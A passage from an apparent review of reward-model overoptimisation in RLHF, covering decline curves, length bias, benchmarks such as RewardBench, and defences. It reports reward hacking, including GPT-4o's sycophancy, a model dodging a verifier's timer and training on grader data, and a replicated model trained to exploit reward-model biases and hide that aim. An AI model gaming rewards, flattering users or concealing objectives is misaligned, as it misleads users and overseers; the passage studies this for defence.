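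Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, so it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall steadily, or fall then rise. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a result that fits none of these patterns closely, from a model trained for legal reasoning on a proxy that rewarded surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so there was never a good point at which to stop.

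The selection method can also affect how performance changes as the number of draws increases. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a modified best-of-n that limits how far the output can stray from the starting policy and whose performance never falls with more draws.

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, rearranges the exact solution of the penalised objective to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss lets trainers fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to write summaries with DPO and two related methods, each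 under seven penalty weights. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, the models performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the hump seems more robust than any particular formula for it.

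### A gold model is not a person

In nearly all these experiments, a model stands in for human judgement, and that model can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among the first ten sampled answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 30,000 samples, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about potholes damaging vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55. Results on single prompts are noisy, but here the gold model also scored the wrong answer higher. The measured decline reflects only the proxy's errors relative to its labels. It leaves out any difference between those labels and what people want, so the real decline may begin earlier.

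In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, policies trained on human preferences improved as the learned reward rose and then got worse. Training on simulated preferences reproduced this decline when the researchers made the simulated choices vary as people's do, but not when they used plain GPT-4 preferences. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels degrade the reward model. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues found a decline with perfectly consistent labels.

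For gentle optimisation, a direct link to human ratings exists. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved that, close to the starting point, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

A√KL + B × KL

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, but Choi and colleagues derived it mathematically rather than by fitting data. A is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and human ratings times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the first term gives a gain of about 0.22 at 0.1 nats. B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, and a negative B means the gain is already levelling off.

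They estimated A and B from 30% of the items in sets of human-rated summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately with both terms than with the first alone. The predictions extend only to 0.1 nats, far short of the several nats at which the best-of-n curves peak, so they support the rise in those curves but not the fall after the peak. When the team trained a model with DPO, it gained about half as much as the ideal solution would at the same KL divergence, as measured by a reward model rather than by people.

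## Reward models exploited in practice, and the defences

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores higher on the proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective. Developers of real systems have no gold model to show them when a policy has begun to do this, so they find out from users' complaints, transcripts of the system's work, or a test that happens to detect it. In some documented cases the policy exploited a learned reward model, and in others a verifier or the test environment.

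### Longer answers

A well-documented flaw in learned reward models is that they give longer replies higher scores regardless of quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter policies on three kinds of preference data: people's judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on answers in technical forums (Stack), and comparisons generated by a language model (RLCD). Replies became longer in all three. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the team grouped replies of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain appeared within groups, so nearly all of it came from longer replies.

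They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content and measured only how close a reply came to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Language models acting as judges then compared each trained policy's replies with those of the starting policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
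| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Labels that favour the longer reply | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Even if the judges favour long replies, that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while replies from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped. It discourages repetitive padding, which is unlikely under the starting policy, so the trained policy may have learned to add description instead.

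People preferred longer replies only slightly more often, yet the reward model's scores track length closely. When the team followed individual examples through training, the model's confidence stayed low on most pairs and was high mainly where it could use length to choose. Most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter reply. The model relied more on length, which is a weak signal but easy to learn, than on better evidence that is hard to learn.

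The bias also appears beyond these datasets. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 replies judged by a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Process reward models also score longer reasoning steps higher even when the logic is the same, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues. The survey suggests that raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Some of the preference may be genuine, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want more detail, and sometimes ask for it, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

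Other flaws are harder to predict. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose and refine hypotheses about biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B often scores replies higher when they contain redundant spacing or made-up content. This model belongs to the Skywork series that led the benchmark comparison described earlier, so a reward model with a high average score can still make errors that a policy could exploit.

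### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

People also tend to rate replies that agree with them higher, so a reward model trained on their ratings learns to reward agreement. Researchers call the result *sycophancy*. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a test of twelve language models in which the larger ones flattered more, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed.

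The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on replies, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

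An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on predicted votes, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted votes count a tenth as much as the primary reward, the honest reply wins by 1.02 to 0.69, but if the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.2. The exploited signal was almost certainly learned, because nobody had yet voted on the replies the policy wrote during training.

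OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched because of the users' reaction. Two days of monitoring, including user feedback, made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

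### Goblins, a judge's vocabulary and a stopwatch

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic.

To find the cause, the researchers compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. No program can verify whether a text sounds nerdy, so this reward was presumably a learned judgement too. Trainers applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion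 without them. OpenAI thinks the pattern spread when later training reused the model's own outputs as examples. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

Exploitation can occur without any change to a model's weights. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process revised a language model's instructions and another language model judged the results. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The exploit was exposed by a separate measure, the system's precision at identifying defects, which did not improve.

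Verifiers and test environments can also be exploited. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, describes two exploits from tests of the model's ability to do AI research. In one test, a verifier timed the model's code to measure how much it sped up the training of a language model. The model moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a simple lookup. In a forecasting test, the model exploited the test environment by finding the data that the grader would use and training on it. Both exploits happened during evaluation, so the immediate harm was a misleading measurement, but a reward computed in the same way would have reinforced the behaviour. A better model of human preferences would not have prevented either exploit. The remedy is to time the whole program and keep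 the test data out of the model's reach.

### A model built to exploit reward models

In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise and rebuild the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

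They first trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then used DPO on pairs of replies, preferring the reply that exploited more of the biases, and left out every example that involved any of five particular biases. The model also came to exploit those five more often, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Training on good examples alone, without comparisons, did not have this effect.

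In the last stage, they trained the model to conceal the objective. Confessions under automated questioning fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the objective. Asking Anthropic's original model to complete a text about an assistant with odd habits had revealed information in 11.4% of samples, but this method failed on the replica. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, was more promising. One feature became active where the model exploited a bias, for instance when it added a film recommendation. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the team doesn't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

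In the replication, a judge model counted items on the list, and no actual reward model had these biases. The study therefore shows that a policy can learn to target a reward model's errors in general and hide that it does so. It does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce such a policy, because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the incentive.

### Several reward models instead of one

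One defence is to train several reward models on the same task and combine their scores. Suppose three models give an ordinary good reply 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, and give a strange reply 3.0, 0.2 and 0.4 because the first model overrates it. Averaging picks the wrong reply, since the strange one averages 1.2 and the good one 1.1. Taking the minimum picks the right one, since the lowest scores are 0.2 and 1.0. However, the minimum also penalises good replies of an unfamiliar kind.

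Neither rule helps with a padded reply that all three models score at about 1.9. Ensemble members often make the same mistake because they learn from the same labels and usually start from the same language model. If the labels favour longer replies, every member can learn to favour them too. Disagreement between members is a sign of *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty from lack of data, and ensembles of world models use it in the same way. It doesn't reveal errors caused by plentiful but misleading data.

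The effect on the average is easy to calculate. If each of k members has an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has an error of variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Five members with independent errors cut the variance to a fifth. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they cut it only to 84%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 80%.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, say that ensembles make rewards more robust, but object to the computing and memory needed to train and run several large models. They instead use one network, which describes each reply by a list of non-negative factors. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, with the same weights for every reply. Both the factors and the weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so the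 model can represent its own uncertainty. Training also pushes most of the factors and weights towards zero, to try to reduce the influence of accidental features such as length.

The team reports less overoptimisation than strong baselines and better results on unfamiliar data. However, sparsity discards only factors that do little to explain the labels, so it may not remove a preference for length if annotators consistently chose longer replies.

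### Taking length out of the score

Developers who know about the length bias can try to correct it directly. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length. For example, if the preferred reply was 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 300, they would drop 200 of the 500. This worked well on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter replies than the starting policy (148 tokens against 203) and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the preferred reply only 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the new policy won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

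Another method added artificial pairs in which a reply to the right prompt beat a reply to a different prompt. It cut the correlation on all three datasets without making the reward model less accurate, but the resulting policies won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. No fix worked on every dataset, and Duan and colleagues add that correcting one bias usually does little to reduce others.

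### Planning for errors of an unknown kind

In robust optimisation, trainers don't need to know which bias to look for. They assume that the reward model may be wrong by up to some amount and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the usual version is too cautious. They minimise the worst-case regret instead of maximising the worst-case reward. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy would under the same true reward.

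Suppose the reward model scores reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and that the two scores may be wrong by up to 2 points in total.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −1 | 1 |
| A 75%, B 25% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The usual method picks the even split, which ignores the reward model's ranking. Minimising regret picks the 75–25 mixture, because an even split would lose a lot if A were truly the better reply. In practice the method adds a small bonus to the reward during training.

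The highest gold reward on prompts held out from training was 1.43 for minimising regret, 1.27 for GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores each reply against others to the same prompt) and 1.20 for PPO. The usual robust method reached only 0.79, worse than using no robust method. Ensembles that take the lowest score may have the same problem, since they are pessimistic in a similar way. Trainers still have to decide how wrong the reward model might be, and the gold reward came from a model, not people.

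Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. They speak of hacking when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the policy worse than where it started. They prove that a penalty for straying guarantees a minimum gain in true reward, and that a more reliable proxy needs a smaller penalty. Their theory calls for two changes to the usual KL penalty. The first is to compare how often the policies reach each state and take each action there, since a small change in actions can lead somewhere very different. The second is to measure the distance with the χ² divergence:

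χ² = Σ (p − q)² / q

Suppose a policy gives a probability of 1% to a reply that the starting policy produces once in a billion times. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100,000. When a reward model has extreme errors on rare replies, a χ² penalty therefore blocks exploits that a KL penalty allows. In simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF, penalising divergence in the states visited gave a higher true reward than penalising divergence in actions alone. Limiting how far a policy can move from the starting policy offers little protection when the reward model is already wrong about common replies.

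### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons during training, and repeated relabelling applies this practice to language models. After each round of optimisation, the trainers refit the reward model to comparisons of the policy's new replies. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, the new comparisons will include padded answers, and annotators can mark them down.

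Wang, Tian and colleagues cite an analysis which found that this routine slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round. Relabelling can correct errors that come from missing data, but not errors that the annotators share. In the GPT-4o update, for example, thumbs-up votes provided a huge amount of fresh feedback on the current system, and they made the flattery worse.

### Whether hacking is built in

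In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that these failures have a common structural cause. Human aims such as truthfulness, safety and tact involve many considerations, and a reward reduces them to one number, so very different replies can earn the same score. The evaluator may be unable to tell a valid proof from a fabricated one, and strong optimisation moves the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. If the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other, they may settle on shared blind spots. They call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of this arrangement.

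Overoptimisation appears with reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n sampling, and policies exploit verifiers as well as learned rewards. Better evaluators don't necessarily help. The survey cites a study in which reward models that reasoned before judging did better on held-out comparisons, but often lost that advantage once trainers optimised a policy against them. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a formal result from 2022 that, under a strict definition, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it is a rescaled version of the true reward.

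Wahi accepts that these forces operate but denies that compression is enough to cause hacking. The harm depends on which replies the evaluator's errors favour, as in Wahi's example with two proxies, and on whether the optimiser can reach those replies. Several cases fit this view. Balancing the Stack data made replies both shorter and better, and OpenAI traced the goblins to one reward signal. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is also consistent with it, since it covers gains from a proxy known to be imperfect.

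Wahi seems right in principle that "inevitable" is too strong, since Khalaf and colleagues showed that the true reward can rise steadily under optimisation against a flawed proxy. Experience gives less support to the idea that the errors are correctable, because developers mostly found them after a policy had exploited them. The goblins were explained months after they first appeared, and a new model had started training in the meantime.

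The disagreement is about whether repeated repairs would eventually leave a reward model with few errors to exploit. Researchers could test this by repeatedly finding an exploit, repairing the reward model and optimising again, while recording whether new exploits become rarer and whether the peak in true quality rises. The closest evidence so far is that repeated relabelling brings shrinking gains. This fits either account, because new errors may keep replacing the old ones, or the policies may have had little left to gain.

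## Evaluating reward models

Developers evaluate a reward model before using computing power to train a policy against it. They usually hold back some of the human comparisons and measure how often the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that the person chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model was right 69.6% of the time on comparisons made by contractors outside its training data.

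But the held-out replies come from older policies, and training pushes the new policy towards replies unlike them. Wahi's policy with five possible replies shows how much this can matter. Proxy A, which overrates two rare replies, correctly orders 94% of the pairs of different replies drawn from the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling with 100 draws returns one of the two overrated replies 98% of the time, and when two replies chosen this way differ, proxy A almost always orders them wrongly. Accuracy also counts misordering two nearly equal replies the same as ranking a worthless reply above a good one.

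### RewardBench and votes on trained policies

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released *RewardBench*, the first shared benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,985 prompts comes with a chosen reply and a rejected one, and a reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the chosen reply higher. The prompts are divided into ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some rejected replies have subtle but verifiable faults, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so the right choice depends less on taste.

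Benchmark scores rose quickly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a 70-billion-parameter model at 95.0%, but argues that a higher score does not always mean less social bias. Some results may have been inflated by benchmark prompts that leaked into training data. The developers of an early Skywork model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

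Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether such scores predict the results of training. They took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its top-scoring reply to each prompt with one picked at random from the ranking, then trained a copy of the Llama model on those pairs with DPO. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days without knowing which model had written which answer.

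| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 38-point gap between the best copy and the original corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. The margin of error is about ±10 points, so the vote results don't reliably distinguish the bottom four copies from the original.

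The nine models' RewardBench ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from the votes. All nine scored high on the benchmark, and the small differences between their scores may have had little to do with usefulness in training, so the correlation doesn't mean that worse reward models train better policies.

Frick and colleagues report that the best predictor, accuracy on 16,038 other Chatbot Arena votes, had a correlation of 0.77 with the final results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak category during training. Both figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the predicting votes and the final votes came from the same website. The team also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category on only nine policies, so the best result may be partly due to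 chance.

They also built a test that can show overoptimisation without training anything. It has 2,555 prompts with 32 replies each, and a program or answer key marks every reply right or wrong. The reward model selects the reply it scores highest from the first one, then from the first two, and so on up to all 32. On a set of coding problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of replies grew. However, the test reaches only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence and applies only where answers can be checked.

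Votes on trained policies come closest to measuring what developers want, because people judge the policy itself. They are slow and expensive to collect, and they can't reveal faults that voters like. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update did well with users who tried it before launch.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built the second version from 1,865 prompts. About 70% came from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests, and the team checked for overlap with twenty common language model evaluations. The last column gives the domain scores of Skywork's eight-billion-parameter scalar model, which had the highest average in their results.

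| Domain | Prompts | How the team knew the right reply | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on which replies were accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics on when to refuse, then a check by hand | 96.7% |
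| Focus | 495 | The wrong replies answered a subtly altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | The team wrote questions with several right answers | 81.2% |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of that drop comes from the format. A reward model that ranks the right reply above any one wrong reply 90% of the time ranks it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors are independent. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other teams' models than for their own, which may mean that other developers had tuned their models to the first version.

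The Ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 4.0 for red, 3.5 for green and 1.0 for brown pass both tests. Scores of 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0 rank the answers correctly but fail the second test, so a policy trained on them would learn to prefer red to green more strongly than green to brown. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties question counts nearly five times as much as one Focus question.

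Reward models did worst on precise instructions, which a simple program can check perfectly. Developers have little reason to use a learned reward there.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose replies, Malik and colleagues had 113 models choose among 16 replies to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the replies they chose.

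The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict from benchmark scores. The team used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that Ai2 had taught to follow instructions, against each of 17 reward models. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same preference data had raised that to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies about as good as the DPO one. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

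The difference was the reward models' lineage, meaning the language model each one started from. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the Tulu model, though both descend from the same Meta base model. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's comparisons while the policy was trained on Ai2's prompts. The gap remained with a different KL penalty, and other benchmarks predicted PPO results no better. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

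The experiment tested only reward models closely related to the policy, because each one had to tokenize text the same way as the policy. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline. Frick and colleagues' results don't fully fit the lineage rule. A Skywork reward model from the same Llama family as their policy brought no gain, while one from the unrelated InternLM2 family brought a 26-point gain. Lineage may matter less with DPO, because the reward model only labels pairs in advance and never scores replies from the policy as the policy changes during training.

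Later work also weakens the case for choosing a reward model by its benchmark score. Wang and colleagues, in their work on diffusion reward models, trained the same Tulu policy against three reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 66.5%, produced the weakest policy on a conversation test (71.5), while one that scored 62.9% produced a better policy (73.6). These scores are close, so the result is weak evidence. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that, for small reward models that judge text about images, benchmark accuracy did not predict the gain from best-of-n. Two of them scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, yet on another the first did 6.6 points better at judging reasoning and 6.4 points worse at spotting invented details. The 0.87 correlation came from 113 models with widely varying scores, and a strong correlation is easier to get across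 such a range than among models with similar scores.

### Scores in 2026

Skywork's model has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1%, ahead of two language-model judges from Contextual AI (82.1% and 80.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%). Gemini scored highest in mathematics, at 89.8%. These general-purpose judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher.

Reports from late 2026 are hard to compare with this table. In Wang and colleagues' September comparison, another Skywork model has the highest RewardBench 2 score, 78.2%. In October, Su and colleagues reported results only for mathematics and safety, where their distilled seven-billion-parameter model averaged 74.7%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain. *VERA* (2026) includes it, but its judges pick one reply without giving scores, so there are no score gaps between right and wrong answers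 to measure.

*VERA* also shows why developers should look beyond the average score. Its eight-billion-parameter judge fell from 81.4% to 50.4% on Safety after further training on general preferences. Older tests have less room to separate the best models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a Skywork model at 96.0% on RM-Bench.

### Individual users and long reports

Personalized RewardBench has 2,830 pairs of replies, and the best model reached 75.94% on it. For each pair, Ma and colleagues had the same language model write a chosen reply that met a particular user's criteria and a rejected reply that avoided them. Human annotators rated the chosen replies at 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the rejected ones at about 1.5. The replies were meant to be equally good otherwise, but the rejected ones scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A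 reward model that knows nothing about the user can therefore get some pairs right by judging general quality.

Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, then checked whether the reward models' ranking on the benchmark matched the ranking of their results. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order was identical, and 0 would mean there was no relation.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-16 | Rank correlation with PPO |
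|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor, but these numbers don't support that. With only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 about one time in four and 0.26 about one time in three. On a measure that gives more weight to the best models, the benchmark scores 0.92 and 0.93, against 0.66 to 0.70 for the older benchmarks, but this measure uses the same six models. The policy also had only half a billion parameters, and a language model judged its replies.

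Long research reports are a harder test for scalar models. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) contains 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question. Most reports are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and those in a set differ in length by at most 10%, so a preference for long answers doesn't help. The models had to pick the best report in each set and, in a separate task, rank all the reports in the set. Random guessing would average about 36%.

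The best language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 78.9%, while the best scalar reward model averaged 63.8%. The Skywork model that scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 scored only 61.6% here. The judges may have had an advantage, because language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the original rankings using detailed rubrics. People who had or were studying for doctorates then removed only the cases where they completely disagreed.

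### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies of people's choices. Across all the pairs where it gives one reply an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that reply 80% of the time. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A prediction of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

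Accuracy does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how a reward model ranks answers. Doubling all the scores would keep every ranking the same, but a gap of 0.8 would become 1.6, raising the predicted preference from 69% to 83%. In the earlier example of answers A and B with β = 1, doubling the scores would also make the best policy give A 88% of the time instead of 73%. An overconfident reward model therefore pushes the policy further than the labels justify, unless the trainers raise the KL penalty.

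Good calibration alone is not enough. If the two replies in each pair are shown in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on the replies in the test, so a reward model can be calibrated on old replies and badly overconfident on new ones.

When several people have rated the same reply, researchers can compare the spread of their ratings with the spread a reward model predicts. Wang and colleagues did this for their diffusion model, using the repeated 0-to-4 helpfulness ratings described earlier. The model's predicted ratings would have to move by 0.80 points on average to match the human distribution, compared with 1.03 if it had predicted the same overall distribution for every reply. The model predicted separate clusters of opinion for 63% of the replies that people had rated both high and low, but also for 38%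 of those on which they nearly agreed, so its predicted spread is at best a rough sign of disagreement.

### Distances between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulated maze, they can compare it with a learned one without training a policy. However, potential shaping can make a plain correlation misleading. In the three-cell corridor described earlier, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same best policy, but their correlation is −0.65 across the four moves that go forward or stay in place.

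Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance in 2020 that avoids this problem. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A, and it cancels any shaping. If ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, then

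distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 between any two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, as the corridor's two rewards do, and 1 between rewards that are exact opposites.

For a chatbot trained on single replies, the same idea means correlating two sets of scores after subtracting each prompt's average. In Wahi's example, with replies drawn from the starting policy, the distance from the true reward is 0.85 for proxy B, which overrates the most common reply. The distance is only 0.19 for proxy A, although proxy A leads to a worse outcome than no optimisation once n reaches 100. Errors on rare replies barely affect a correlation, so the distance depends heavily on which behaviour the researchers include. Most uses of RLHF also have no known true reward to compare with.

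### Forecasting the human gain

PACE, an October 2026 method by Choi and colleagues, uses people's ratings in place of a true reward. At least two people rate each of, say, 300 items, and the reward model scores the same items. Developers use the ratings and scores to estimate how much human-rated quality will rise under gentle optimisation, before they generate the larger set of replies from which the system will choose. Having a second person rate every item adds 300 judgements, but developers can reuse the ratings for other reward models.

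PACE's forecast uses the two-term formula given earlier, so it can distinguish between two reward models that correlate equally well with human ratings. On a set of rated summaries, optimisation to 0.1 nats raised quality by 0.21 points on average. PACE's forecast was off by 0.017 points, while a forecast from the correlation alone was off by 0.031. More flexible statistical methods did about as well with the same ratings.

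Choi and colleagues checked the forecast only up to 0.1 nats. Choosing the better of two replies already moves the policy about 0.19 nats, and only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined stayed within the checked range. A forecast that the gain is levelling off also doesn't show where quality will start to fall. Extreme scores can distort the estimated levelling-off. When they raised 1% of the scores in a set of rated stories by eight standard deviations, the new estimates had a correlation of −0.11 with the originals. When scores have heavy tails, Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the forecast both with and without the levelling-off term, recalculating after limiting the influence of extreme scores, or narrowing the range.

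## Training a world model on interaction data

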